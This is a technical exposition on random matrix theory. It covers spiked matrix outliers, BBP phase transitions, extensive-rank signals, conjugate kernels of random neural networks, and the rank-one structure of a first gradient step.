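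The theorems assume that the spike is independent of the noise. If u and v were instead the top singular vectors of Z, the top singular value of M would be s₁(Z) + θ, and every positive θ would produce an outlier with an alignment of 1. Training creates a subtler dependence, which calculations for longer training have to account for.

The spike must also have no special orientation relative to the noise. A is a weighted average of z/(z² − sₖ²) with weights uₖ², and it equals φ(z) only if the weights are even enough. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi ensure this by requiring the distribution of the entries of u and v to satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, which keeps such averages very close to their means. If the noise is rotationally invariant, the spike can have any orientation, even along a single coordinate, because the noise's singular vectors point in uniformly random directions.

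The number of spikes r must stay fixed because the determinant is of a 2r × 2r matrix whose entries each have a random error of about 1/√q. These errors vanish as q grows if r is fixed. But the errors in an r × r block form a random matrix with a norm of about 2√(r/q), which does not vanish if r grows in proportion to q.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi assume only that the dimensions satisfy p/q → c for some c between 0 and 1, including 0. At c = 0 the bulk shrinks to the point 1 and D(z) = 1/(z² − 1), which is infinite at the edge. The threshold is therefore zero, and every fixed θ > 0 gives an outlier at √(1 + θ²). The theorem does not cover spikes whose strength shrinks along with the width of the bulk.

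### The density near the edge

When the noise density falls like (b − t)^κ at the edge, the threshold is positive only if κ > 0, and the 2011 theorem gives zero alignment below it only if κ ≤ 1. Both conditions come from integrals over the distance to the edge, x = b − t. In φ(b), the density is multiplied by a factor of about 1/(2x) near the edge, so the integral behaves like that of x^(κ−1), which is finite only for κ > 0. The slope φ′ has x² in the denominator, so it behaves like the integral of x^(κ−2), which diverges for κ ≤ 1.

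If κ ≤ 0, the threshold is zero, though this may be of little practical use. For example, κ = 0 for a square noise matrix whose singular values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Solving φ(z) = 1/θ then gives an outlier at coth(1/θ) for every positive θ. At θ = 0.2, this outlier is only 0.00009 above the edge.

If 0 < κ ≤ 1, D′ is infinite at the edge. The alignment formula has D′ in its denominator, so the alignment starts from zero at the threshold and grows continuously.

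If κ > 1, D′ is finite at the edge and the formula gives a positive alignment at the threshold. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) works out this case for symmetric matrices. In one of its examples, the noise is a diagonal matrix plus an N × N symmetric Gaussian matrix with entries of variance σ²/N. The diagonal matrix's entries lie between 0 and 5, and their density falls to zero quadratically at 5. With σ² = 2, the paper's equations give a bulk edge at 5.6 and a threshold at 3.33, where the alignment jumps from 0 to 0.57.

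The jump depends on the relative sizes of the two parts of the noise. If σ² exceeds about 8.3 in this example, the Gaussian part restores the usual square-root edge (κ = 1/2), and the transition is continuous again.

In the discontinuous case, few eigenvalues lie near the edge, so the largest eigenvalue of a finite matrix typically falls short of b by an amount of order N^(−1/(κ+1)). An outlier only has to separate from that eigenvalue, not from b, so a spike can produce an informative outlier before reaching the asymptotic threshold. For the example above with N = 1,000, the scaling argument of Bocchi and colleagues gives a threshold of roughly 2.7 instead of 3.33. The exact threshold varies a good deal from sample to sample. They averaged 10,000 simulated matrices at each setting, and the curves for different sizes coincided after rescaling by the predicted power of N.

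Farther below the threshold, the top eigenvector is no better aligned with the spike than a random vector. The evidence is the scaling argument and the simulations, since the 2011 theorem does not cover κ > 1. In earlier work on the Hessian of the loss in overparameterised two-layer networks, the asymptotic theory greatly overestimated the threshold seen in numerical experiments. Bocchi and colleagues attribute this to the early outliers.

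### Fixed directions and finite sizes

A spike confined to a few rows is still predictable if all noise entries are independent with the same variance. For a spike on row 1 alone, A is the first diagonal entry of z(z²I − ZZᵀ)⁻¹. All rows are statistically alike, so every diagonal entry is close to their average, φ(z).

Ding (2017), in *High dimensional deformed rectangular matrices with applications in matrix denoising*, uses a strong form of this fact to prove that the Gaussian formulas for the limits hold for any fixed u and v, including sparse ones. The noise entries need not be Gaussian, but they must have finite moments of every order.

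Ding also proves rates of convergence. Up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of q, the squared outlier lies within √((θ − θ̄)/q) of ρ², and the alignments of a well-separated spike lie within 1/√(q(θ − θ̄)) of their limits. Near the threshold, the error bound for the position shrinks and the one for the alignments grows. Both results hold once θ exceeds the threshold by more than about q^(−1/3), which is 0.063 for q = 4,000. The spike of strength 0.75 in the earlier table is only 0.043 above its threshold of 0.707, so it is still inside the transition window.

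The rates also show when two spikes count as separate. The 2011 theorem treats any two different strengths as distinct because it describes the limit of infinite matrix size. In Ding's theorem, the strengths must differ by more than about 1/√(q(θ − θ̄)); otherwise, the observed vectors mix the two true directions. For c = 0.25, q = 4,000 and strengths near 1, this threshold is roughly 0.03.

To test the rates, Ding simulated rank-one signals with sparse vectors and θ = 2 in Gaussian noise. He used 181 matrix sizes between 200 and 2,000, with 1,000 repetitions at each size. The average errors, divided by the predicted rates, stayed roughly constant across the sizes.

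### Noise of unequal variance

If some rows are noisier than others, the diagonal entries of z(z²I − ZZᵀ)⁻¹ differ from row to row, and it matters which rows carry the spike. The primary theorem is by Bigot and Male (2019), in *Freeness over the diagonal and outliers detection in deformed random matrices*. They treat symmetric matrices with complex Gaussian noise, and the rectangular case follows from the same block matrix that the 2011 proof uses. Let entry (i, j) of the noise have variance wᵢⱼ/q. Each row then has its own function gᵢ(z) and each column its own hⱼ(z), which solve

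gᵢ = 1/(z − Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ/q)
hⱼ = 1/(z − Σᵢ wᵢⱼgᵢ/q)

For one spike, the condition for an outlier at z becomes

(Σᵢ uᵢ²gᵢ(z)) · (Σⱼ vⱼ²hⱼ(z)) = 1/θ²

If u and v are spread evenly, the two sums are the plain averages φ and φ̃, and the result reduces to the 2011 theorem. If u and v are localised, the position of the outlier depends on where they are concentrated. Bigot and Male add that with several spikes there is no longer a canonical way to match each outlier to one spike. This is because the sum of uᵢu′ᵢgᵢ over the rows can be nonzero even when u and u′ are orthogonal.

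Bigot and Male's own error bound applies to complex z at a distance from the real axis that may shrink slowly as the matrix grows. Outliers are real, so locating them rigorously requires a sharper law that covers real z outside the bulk. They quote such a law from other mathematicians' work.

A worked case shows the size of the effect. Let c = 0.25, and let half of the rows have noise variance 0.5/q and the other half 1.5/q, so that the average is still 1/q. The bulk edge rises from 1.50 to 1.68. For a spike confined to rows of variance w/q, the condition simplifies to w + θ² > 2.03. Signal and noise variance simply add up, so a spike on the quiet rows has further to go. Dividing each row by its noise level restores equal variance and changes the thresholds, given here in terms of the original θ:

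| Rows that carry the spike | Threshold in the original matrix | Threshold after rescaling the rows |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet half | 1.24 | 0.50 |
| All rows equally | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Noisy half | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Rescaling helps most where the noise was low, and it makes a spike on the noisy rows slightly harder to see.

In practice the variances are unknown, so Landa and colleagues estimate row and column scalings from the observed matrix. Their method relies on quantities like gᵢ approaching a known value once the average noise variance is the same in every row and every column. Under suitable conditions, equalizing these averages restores the Marchenko–Pastur law and its edge, even if the individual variances still differ. They prove error bounds for the estimated scalings if the rank grows slowly and the signal vectors are not too concentrated on a few coordinates. They also prove that for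 randomly oriented signals the rescaling does not weaken the spikes in the limit.

In one simulated matrix, 20 of 31 apparent outliers remained after rescaling. Across 11 biological datasets, the rescaled spectra closely followed the Marchenko–Pastur law. The fit was worse in simulations with strongly dependent noise entries, so a poor fit can indicate that the model is wrong.

### Many spikes at once

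Real signals may have dozens of components, but the theory for a fixed number of spikes can fail with fewer. Landau, Mel and Ganguli (2023), in *Singular vectors of sums of rectangular random matrices and optimal estimation*, simulated 1,000 × 500 matrices with r equal spikes, ten matrices at each setting. The top singular value and its singular vector both departed substantially from the formulas with r as low as 10. The formulas also failed when the leading spike was stronger than the others.

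The errors in the determinant explain the size of the discrepancy. For ten equal spikes, the formulas predict ten outliers at the same point, but the random errors spread them into a band. When the spikes are strong, the band extends about √(2r/q) to either side of the predicted point, which is 0.14 for r = 10 and q = 1,000. A single outlier typically varies by only 0.03.

To describe such signals, Landau and colleagues let the rank grow with the matrix so that γ = r/p stays fixed, a regime called extensive rank. Let φ and φ̃ now be the averages over the singular values of the observed matrix M instead of Z. For r spikes of equal strength θ in Gaussian noise, their result is equivalent to

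[(z − φ̃)φ − 1] · [(z − φ̃)(z − cφ) − θ²] = γθ²

Since φ̃ = cφ + (1 − c)/z, this is a quartic equation for φ, and its solution gives the density of singular values. At γ = 0 the right side vanishes and the equation splits into two parts. The first bracket gives the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the second gives the outlier condition D(z) = 1/θ². When γ is positive, the two parts are coupled, so the spikes change the shape of the bulk and affect one another.

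As θ grows, the spectrum starts as a single bulk with one peak, develops a second peak while still connected, and finally splits into a noise bulk and a signal bulk. With c = 0.7 and γ = 0.25, for example, these three shapes occur at θ = 0.8, 1.5 and 2, respectively. The threshold for a single spike at this c is θ = 0.915, well below the value at which the bulks separate.

With many equal spikes, singular vectors can align with the signal even when the spectrum has no separate bulk. The meaningful measure of alignment is then the squared length of an observed vector's projection onto the span of the true vectors, which is γ for a random vector. Landau and colleagues found that it rises smoothly with θ. At c = 0.7 and γ = 0.1, the top singular vectors already overlapped significantly with the signal space at θ = 0.75, although the spectrum had neither a separate bulk nor a second peak. Their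 formulas agreed with simulations of 1,400 × 2,000 matrices. A lack of outliers is therefore weaker evidence against a signal when the signal may have many components.

The theory also gives a better way to remove noise. The usual method shrinks each observed singular value on its own, while the extensive-rank formula uses the whole spectrum. When Landau and colleagues tested 1,000 × 500 matrices, the extensive-rank formula gave a smaller error at every rank above 5, across all the strengths they tried.

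Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, ask how strong the spikes must be for the whole band to separate from the noise. For small γ they find

θ² ≈ √c · (1 + (3/2)(1 + √c)^(2/3) · γ^(1/3))

Because of the cube root, even a small rank ratio noticeably raises the critical strength. For ten equal spikes in a 1,000 × 4,000 matrix, γ = 0.01, and the formula gives a critical strength of about 0.84 instead of 0.71.

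A rough argument gives the same exponent. Let δ be the excess of θ over the single-spike threshold. The distance from the bulk edge to the predicted outlier grows like δ², while the half-width of the band is of order √(γδ). The band separates from the bulk when the distance exceeds the half-width, which requires δ to be at least of order γ^(1/3). At larger γ, the critical strength rises to a maximum and then falls as the signal approaches full rank.

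Forner and colleagues use the replica method from statistical physics, which involves an unproved exchange of limits. Their equation for the spectrum nevertheless reproduces an earlier theorem of Dozier and Silverstein, and it closely matched simulations of 2,000 × 1,000 matrices with γ = 0.2.

### Very long matrices

When q grows much faster than p, the bulk is only about 2√c wide, and a spike near the threshold produces an outlier only a small multiple of √c from the edge. Feldman explains that the original proof fails here because it shows only that the errors tend to zero, when they must be small compared with √c. His replacement proof covers random spike directions, or any fixed directions if the noise is Gaussian.

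*Long Random Matrices and Tensor Unfolding* (Ben Arous, Huang and Huang, 2021) removes the restriction on directions, allowing any fixed u and v. It also allows non-Gaussian noise with finite moments of every order, and lets q grow as fast as any fixed power of p. The formulas for the outlier and the alignments are the usual Gaussian ones with the actual ratio p/q in place of c, and the threshold is still (p/q)^(1/4). The width of the transition, relative to the threshold, is about p^(−1/3), so it depends only on the shorter side. With 1,000 rows, a spike has to be roughly 10% above the threshold to stand out clearly.

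Simulated matrices with 1,000 rows and about 31,600 columns illustrate the result. The bulk edge is at 1.18 and the threshold at 0.42. A spike twice as strong as the threshold should produce an outlier at 1.34, with a left alignment of 0.90 and a right alignment of 0.39. Feldman's limit for the right alignment is zero, but the alignment falls only in proportion to √(p/q), so even a matrix this wide retains some information about the longer, right singular vector.

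## Theorems on networks with random weights

An untrained network passes data through random weights and then a nonlinear function. A pattern in the data therefore reaches the features through the same weights that produce the noise, so the features are not the sum of separate signal and noise matrices. Several theorems still show exactly when such a pattern produces an outlier in the conjugate kernel and how well the outlier's eigenvector matches the pattern. They apply to random-feature models and to any network before its first training step.

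### The Hermite expansion and the linear share

The first step is to split the activation function into parts. The Hermite polynomials begin 1, x, (x² − 1)/√2 and (x³ − 3x)/√6. When x is a standard Gaussian variable ξ, they are uncorrelated and all but the constant have mean 0 and variance 1. An activation function therefore has an expansion

σ(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂(x² − 1)/√2 + a₃(x³ − 3x)/√6 + …

where each coefficient is the average of σ(ξ) times the matching polynomial. The variance of σ(ξ) is a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …, and the linear share b² is the fraction that comes from a₁². The quadratic share is the fraction from a₂².

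| Activation | Linear share | Quadratic share |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 0 |
| tanh | 0.93 | 0 |
| ReLU | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Sign | 0.64 | 0 |
| Absolute value | 0 | 0.88 |

From here on, σ(ξ) has mean 0 and variance 1, so that a₁ = b. Any activation meets this condition after shifting and rescaling.

If two Gaussian variables have correlation ρ, the expansion gives a₁²ρ + a₂²ρ² + a₃²ρ³ + … as the average product of their activations. A neuron with Gaussian weights receives a Gaussian input from each example, and for two examples x and x′ of length 1 these inputs have correlation x·x′. Setting ρ = x·x′ in the series therefore gives each entry of the expected kernel, the average of the conjugate kernel over the random weights.

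In high dimensions, two unrelated examples have an inner product of only about 1/√d, so higher powers shrink quickly. The cubic terms have size d^(−3/2), and an n × n matrix of such entries has a norm of at most about n·d^(−3/2), which vanishes when n and d grow together. The linear terms are large enough to matter. On the diagonal ρ is 1, and all the shares add up to 1. With examples in the rows of the data matrix X, and leaving the quadratic term aside for now, the expected kernel is approximately

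b²XXᵀ + (1 − b²)I

The nonlinear part of the activation acts like independent noise of variance 1 − b² added to each example's features.

### Gaussian equivalence

The same substitution works on the feature matrix itself. With W holding one weight vector per row, Gaussian equivalence replaces the nonlinear features σ(XWᵀ) by

bXWᵀ + √(1 − b²)E

where E is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries. Benigni and Péché (2022), in *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks*, credit Péché's earlier work with the proof that the two versions have the same limiting distribution of eigenvalues when both the data and the weights are random with independent entries. That result concerns the bulk and leaves room for a few extra outliers.

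Other work uses Gaussian equivalence to predict the training and test errors of a model fitted on the features. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, note that this equivalence has been established for random features when n, N and d grow in proportion, but prove that it can fail when n and N grow like d².

Their clearest example compares two targets for which the equivalent Gaussian model gives identical predictions. One is a single-index target, a polynomial in the projection of the input onto one direction. The other is a polynomial of the same degree with random coefficients spread over all directions. In simulations with d = 50 and ReLU features, the Gaussian predictions held for the random polynomial whatever the loss, but for the single-index target only if both the training and test losses were quadratic.

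This happens because the fitted predictor for a single-index target contains a multiple of (u·x)² − 1, where u is the target's direction. This variable is skewed and does not become Gaussian however large d is. A quadratic loss depends only on means and covariances, which the Gaussian model matches, but the hinge loss and the classification error depend on the whole distribution. Wen and colleagues repair the model by keeping this low-dimensional component unchanged and replacing only the rest with Gaussians.

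### How a spike passes through a layer

Wang and colleagues treat networks with any fixed number of hidden layers, each as random as the first. They assume the following:

- The number of examples, the input dimension and all the widths grow in proportion, and the weights are independent standard Gaussians.
- The examples are nearly orthonormal, meaning that their lengths differ from 1, and their inner products from 0, by much less than n^(−1/3). Independent examples in high dimensions satisfy this, but near-duplicates do not.
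- The input kernel XXᵀ has a limiting bulk and a fixed number of outliers.
- The activation is smooth with bounded first and second derivatives, b is not zero, and the quadratic coefficient a₂ is zero. Odd functions such as tanh qualify.

Consider one layer of width N, and let γ = n/N now stand for the number of examples per neuron. Suppose the kernel entering the layer has an outlier λ. The activation first moves it to

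Λ = b²λ + 1 − b²

which is closer to 1, and does the same to every eigenvalue t of the bulk. Call the distribution of the shifted bulk ν. These are the eigenvalues of the expected kernel, the one that infinitely many neurons would produce. A finite number of neurons adds sampling noise, which moves the outlier to

λ′ = Λ · (1 + γ ∫ t/(Λ − t) dν(t))

The new kernel has this outlier only if

γ ∫ t²/(Λ − t)² dν(t) < 1

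Otherwise the bulk absorbs it, and it does not reappear in later layers. The integral grows when Λ is close to the shifted bulk, and the factor γ makes it smaller for wide layers. If the outlier survives, the alignment of its eigenvector with the original pattern is multiplied by

(1 − γ ∫ t²/(Λ − t)² dν(t)) / (1 + γ ∫ t/(Λ − t) dν(t))

The output λ′ and the new bulk then enter the next layer in the same way. After several layers, the alignment is the input alignment multiplied by all of these factors.

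When the input is itself a low-rank signal plus Gaussian noise, the analysis starts from the theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi. The data matrix has n rows and d columns, so c = n/d and the threshold for an input outlier is c^(1/4). The left alignment formula gives how well the top left singular vector recovers the pattern across examples. A mixture of a few balanced classes is an input of this kind, with the class memberships as the pattern.

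Wang and colleagues also prove that if the input has no spikes, no hidden layer has outliers. Any outlier in a network with random weights must therefore come from the data.

### A worked case

The formulas simplify when there are far fewer examples than input dimensions. The theorem requires n/d to approach a positive number, so this case is the limit of its formulas as that number goes to zero. The input bulk then shrinks to the point 1, and a spike of strength θ gives an input eigenvalue of 1 + θ². The input alignment is 1, so all the loss of alignment happens in the hidden layer.

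After the activation, the eigenvalue is 1 + b²θ². The layer formulas then reduce to the Gaussian ones for a spike of strength bθ instead of θ, with γ in place of c. The kernel eigenvalue is the square of the outlying singular value, and the alignment is the left one. An outlier appears only if b²θ² exceeds √γ. With γ = 0.25, or four neurons per example, and θ = 1, the bulk of the kernel ends at 2.25, and the results depend on the activation as follows:

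| Linear share b² | Largest kernel eigenvalue | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear network) | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.93 (tanh) | 2.45 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 2.36 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 2.25 (edge) | 0 |

At a share of 0.4, b²θ² is 0.4, which is below the threshold √γ = 0.5. The kernel's top eigenvector therefore has no alignment with the pattern, even though the pattern is clearly visible in the input. Doubling the share to 0.8 raises the alignment to 0.46.

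A second hidden layer of the same width absorbs the spike even at a share of 0.8. The first layer's outlier of 2.36 moves to Λ = 2.09, while the shifted bulk extends to 2.00. The absorption integral times γ is then about 1.55, above the limit of 1. If both layers have ten neurons per example instead of four, the spike survives, and the alignment is 0.75 after the first layer and 0.42 after the second.

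### Depth and width in simulations

Each layer's factor lies strictly between 0 and 1, so in a random network the number of outliers and the alignments can only fall with depth. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with 5,000 examples from a Gaussian mixture, an arctan activation, and 15,000 units in the input and in each hidden layer. The mixture has three spikes of strengths 2.0, 1.18 and 1.0, all above the input threshold of 0.76.

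According to the formulas, all three spikes produce outliers in the input kernel, two still do after the first hidden layer, and only the strongest does after the second, with its alignment falling from 0.90 to 0.80 to 0.70. The weakest spike disappears even though arctan is nearly linear, with a linear share of about 0.96. Sampling noise is the main cause, because at θ = 1 and these proportions even a linear layer would leave the spike exactly at the threshold.

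A second set of simulations used tanh networks with a single spike of strength 2.5, widths from 2,048 to 10,240, and ten runs for each setting. The alignment between the top eigenvector and the class labels fell with depth, but lasted through more layers in wider networks. In the limit of infinite width with everything else fixed, γ is zero, so the outlier stays at the position set by the activation and the alignment factor is 1. Training the weights can also reverse the loss of alignment, and the same paper has a theorem for that case.

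### A determinant without independence

The derivation for signal-plus-noise matrices relied on the signal and the noise being independent. A linear network has an equivalent property. Each neuron's activations across the examples form a Gaussian vector. Its component along the spike direction is uncorrelated with the rest and, because the vector is Gaussian, independent of it. The matrix therefore splits into two independent blocks, and standard formulas for block matrices complete the derivation.

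A nonlinear activation breaks this argument. The component along the spike is still uncorrelated with the others, but all of them are functions of the same weight vector, so they are no longer independent. Wang and colleagues get around this by never splitting the matrix. Let K be the conjugate kernel and let the columns of V be the r spike eigenvectors of the expected kernel. For any number α,

det(K − zI) = det(K − zI − αVVᵀ) · det(I + αVᵀ(K − zI − αVVᵀ)⁻¹V)

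Subtracting αVVᵀ with a large α moves the eigenvalues associated with the spike directions far from z. The first determinant is then non-zero everywhere outside the bulk, so the outliers are exactly the roots of the second determinant, which is only r × r.

For one spike, this second determinant has a simple limit. Let m(z) be the average of 1/(t − z) over the eigenvalues t of the N × N version of the kernel, which compares neurons instead of examples. Then Vᵀ(K − zI − αVVᵀ)⁻¹V approaches −1/(z + α + z·m(z)Λ). Setting the determinant to zero gives

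m(z) = −1/Λ

The artificial number α has cancelled, and solving for z gives the formula for λ′ above.

The hard part is showing that the limit is correct. The error is an average of N dependent terms, one per neuron, each with mean zero and size of order one. If the terms were strongly correlated, the error would not shrink. Wang and colleagues show that the correlations are weak enough for the average to be of order 1/√N. Their proof requires only that the neurons are independent given the previous layer and that quadratic expressions in the activations stay close to their averages. A single neuron's activations can depend on one another. The resulting outlier formula is the same as for a linear model with the same covariance.

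### Outliers that come from the architecture

The assumption that a₂ = 0 removes outliers that exist without any signal in the data. They arise because the lengths of random vectors vary slightly. If an example is slightly longer than average, its inputs to all the neurons have a slightly larger variance, say 1 + δ. If the activation has a quadratic part, this shifts the average output by about δ/2 times the average of σ″(ξ). The example's whole row of the feature matrix shifts in the same direction, and the row shifts across all examples add a rank-one term. The neurons' weight vectors also vary in length, which shifts the columns in the same way and adds a second rank-one term.

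Each shift is tiny, since δ is of order 1/√d, but over thousands of entries the shifts add up to a spike of fixed strength. How much the lengths vary depends on the kurtosis of the entries, which is their average fourth power divided by the square of their variance. The kurtosis is 3 for Gaussian entries and 1 for entries of ±1, for which all vectors have exactly the same length and the shifts disappear.

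Benigni and Péché prove that this matters for the largest eigenvalue. They take data and weights with independent entries and a very smooth activation. If the average of σ″(ξ) is zero, the largest eigenvalue converges to the bulk edge. If the activation has a quadratic part but no linear one, it has the same limit as for a Gaussian matrix plus a constant matrix, with strength squared equal to

(average of σ″(ξ)/2)² · κ · N/d

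where κ is the larger of the two kurtoses minus 1, and the kernel is scaled by the number of examples.

The simulations use σ(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, inputs of ±1, as many neurons as input dimensions, and ten times as many examples. Weights of ±1 produce no outlier. The formula predicts an outlier at 2.20 for Gaussian weights, and at 1.98 for a mixture of three-quarters Gaussian and one-quarter ±1 weights. The bulk is the same in all three cases and ends at 1.73. An outlier in a feature matrix can therefore come from the weight initialisation.

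For activations with both a linear and a quadratic part, Benigni and Péché prove that the largest eigenvalue behaves like that of the Gaussian-equivalent model plus a rank-two matrix. They expect the D-transform to give its position but do not prove this, and they leave the eigenvectors open. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) settles both questions for Gaussian weights and noise. The two architectural outliers have the same limiting position, and their eigenvectors are partly aligned with the constant vector and with the vector of average activations per example.

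They also show that these outliers appear only if

a₂²/b² > 1 + √(d/n)

An activation whose quadratic share is no larger than its linear share therefore never produces these outliers. Cranston and colleagues give GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, as an example. By the shares in the table above, a centred ReLU also meets this condition, although the theorem covers only smooth activations. Without centring, ReLU still has the much larger outlier caused by its positive average.

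### A nonlinearity applied directly to signal plus noise

In the worked case, the inputs to the neurons behaved like a spiked matrix with independent noise, because examples in very high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The activation then acted on each entry separately. Two independent papers studied this operation for general functions. Feldman's *Spectral Properties of Elementwise-Transformed Spiked Matrices* (2023) covers rectangular and symmetric matrices, and *Spectral Phase Transitions in Non-Linear Wigner Spiked Models* (2023), by Guionnet, Ko and colleagues, mainly covers symmetric ones.

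Each signal entry x is small compared with the noise entry z, so f(z + x) is close to f(z) + x·f′(z). The first term is a new noise matrix with independent entries. Replacing f′(z) by its average in the second term adds only a vanishing error, provided the signal is not concentrated in a few rows or columns, and turns that term into the original signal times a constant. Feldman proves that, once the noise is rescaled to variance 1, the singular values and vectors have the same limits as for a spike of strength τθ. For Gaussian noise, τ² is the linear share.

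Applying ReLU to a spiked matrix with c = 0.5 raises the detection threshold from 0.84 to 0.98. Alignments averaged over 25 simulated 5,000 × 2,500 matrices agreed closely with the predictions. Feldman's version does not require f to be differentiable, so it also covers step functions.

A well-chosen entrywise function can lower the threshold when the noise is non-Gaussian, but not when it is Gaussian, because the linear share is then at most 1. For a symmetric matrix with two-humped noise, Feldman finds that the best function lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.587. For Cauchy noise, whose heavy tails violate the assumptions of the 2011 theorem, the untransformed matrix gives no information about a spike of fixed strength. Setting entries larger than about 2.03 in absolute value to zero makes the theory apply again.

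### When the linear part vanishes

If τ = 0, as for the absolute value with Gaussian noise, a spike of fixed strength produces no outlier, and the signal has to come through a higher term of the expansion. Let k be the smallest positive order with a nonzero Hermite coefficient, which is 2 for |x| and 3 for x³ − 3x.

Guionnet and colleagues consider an N × N symmetric matrix with signal entries γxᵢxⱼ/√N, where N is now the matrix size and γ the signal strength. The surviving term has entries proportional to (γxᵢxⱼ/√N)^k. After the usual division of the matrix by √N, this is a rank-one matrix with a norm of order γ^k · N^((1−k)/2). It stays comparable to the noise only if γ grows like

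N^((1 − 1/k)/2)

which is N^(1/4) for the absolute value and N^(1/3) for the cubic function. Before deriving these rates, Guionnet and colleagues fitted exponents of about 0.25 and 0.33 to simulated matrices. After rescaling by the predicted power of N, the curves for different sizes collapsed onto the theoretical one. Feldman obtains the same rates for rectangular matrices.

With a Gaussian signal vector, the threshold is γ = 1 without any nonlinearity. After taking absolute values, the formula gives a threshold of 0.71·N^(1/4), which is 4.0 for N = 1,000 and 8.0 for N = 16,000. The neglected terms shrink only like N^(−1/(2k)), so the limit is less accurate for matrices of a given size when k is larger.

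Above the threshold, the top eigenvector aligns with the vector of k-th powers xᵢ^k, not with x. For even k, this vector contains no information about the signs of the entries of x. *Signal-Plus-Noise Decomposition of Nonlinear Spiked Random Matrix Models* (2024) applies a related decomposition to the recovery of signed signals and finds that the structure of the signal part changes at a series of critical strengths.

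The powers can be useful in a classification problem. Cranston and colleagues study the Gaussian version of the XOR problem, in which the data form four clusters of equal size, centred at μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂. The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ are orthogonal and both have length r, measured in units of the noise. The first two clusters have one label and the last two have the other, so a quadratic function of the input separates the labels but no linear function does.

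When r is fixed and n, d and N grow in proportion, the data can produce two outliers in the conjugate kernel of a random layer. The outliers' eigenvectors show the four clusters, but Cranston and colleagues prove that these eigenvectors become orthogonal to the vector of labels. They simulated 5,000 examples with d = N = 15,000, a ReLU activation and r = 6. The examples formed four clear clusters when plotted along the top two eigenvectors, but the clusters kept the original XOR arrangement, so no straight line can divide them by label. They attribute this to the Gaussian-equivalent model, in which the layer is a linear map plus noise.

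They find two ways for a random layer to do better. In one, r grows like n^(1/4), the same rate as for k = 2 in the entrywise model, and the quadratic part of the activation can then produce an outlier whose eigenvector aligns with the labels. This outlier is of moderate size, and finding it requires first projecting out the two much larger outliers that reflect the clusters.

The other way is to use many more examples, since a fixed r is enough if n grows like d². With n = d(d + 1)/2, the expected kernel has a label-aligned outlier once r exceeds √2, and so does the kernel of a finite-width layer if a further condition like the absorption condition holds. Both ways require a non-zero a₂, which rules out tanh. The activations that keep the kernel free of architectural outliers under Wang and colleagues' assumptions therefore can never make the XOR labels visible in it.

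## Theorems on one small gradient step

A layer with random weights can only pass on patterns already in its input, but training can add a pattern to the weights themselves. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what the first gradient step adds. The inputs are Gaussian noise without spikes and the initial weights are also Gaussian, so an outlier in the updated weights can only come from the gradient.

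### The network and the learning rate

The network has N neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ hⱼσ(wⱼ·x)

where the hⱼ are the output weights. The entries of each weight vector wⱼ start as independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, so the vector has length close to 1. The hⱼ start with variance 1/N. The examples are standard Gaussian vectors of dimension d, the labels are yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) plus independent noise, and n, d and N grow in proportion. As in the last section, the activation has mean 0 and variance 1 under Gaussian input, and b is its linear coefficient.

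Ba and colleagues freeze the output weights and take one gradient step on the first layer, using the squared error and a learning rate of η√N. The √N offsets the 1/√N in the network's definition.

How large η should be depends on whether one measures matrices by their largest singular value or by their Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). The starting weight matrix W₀ has a largest singular value close to 1 + √(N/d) and a Frobenius norm of about √N. The gradient step adds a nearly rank-one matrix, for which both are of order η. A constant η is therefore enough to make the change comparable to W₀ in largest singular value, although each neuron moves by only about 1/√N of its own length. If η shrinks to zero, the step has no effect on the test error in the limit. If η grows like √N, the change is also comparable to W₀ in Frobenius norm, and the network behaves quite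 differently (the next section covers growing learning rates). If η grows faster than √N, the inputs to the neurons diverge.

### Why the gradient is nearly rank one

The step changes the weight vector of neuron j by

Δwⱼ = (ηhⱼ/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ

Integration by parts shows that the average slope of the activation, the mean of σ′(ξ) for a standard Gaussian ξ, equals b. Ba and colleagues write the slope as b plus a remainder with mean zero, which splits the update into three parts:

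- The average slope combined with the labels gives (ηb/n)hⱼXᵀy. This is the same vector Xᵀy for every neuron, multiplied by a different number hⱼ, so over all neurons it forms a rank-one matrix.
- The remainder of the slope varies from neuron to neuron and from example to example. Its squared entries can add up to as much as those of the rank-one part, but they spread over so many directions that the largest singular value is tiny.
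- The network's own output f(xᵢ) is of order 1/√N at the start, because the output weights are small and have random signs. Its contribution vanishes too.

They prove that, with probability tending to one, the second and third parts together have a largest singular value at most a constant times log²(n)/√n of the gradient's. The argument also works for other losses with a well-behaved derivative, such as the logistic loss. The updated weight matrix, with one neuron per row, is therefore

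W₁ ≈ W₀ + (ηb/n) h(Xᵀy)ᵀ

### The outlier in the updated weights

The gradient depends on the starting weights W₀, and the theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi does not allow this dependence. But the rank-one part of the gradient contains only X, y and h, which don't depend on W₀, so all of the dependence is in the two parts that vanish. Weyl's bound shows that dropping those parts doesn't change the singular values in the limit. The Davis–Kahan theorem shows the same for the top singular vector, as long as there is a gap below the top singular value. These bounds are too weak to handle the noise W₀ itself, but they work here because the dropped parts shrink to zero.

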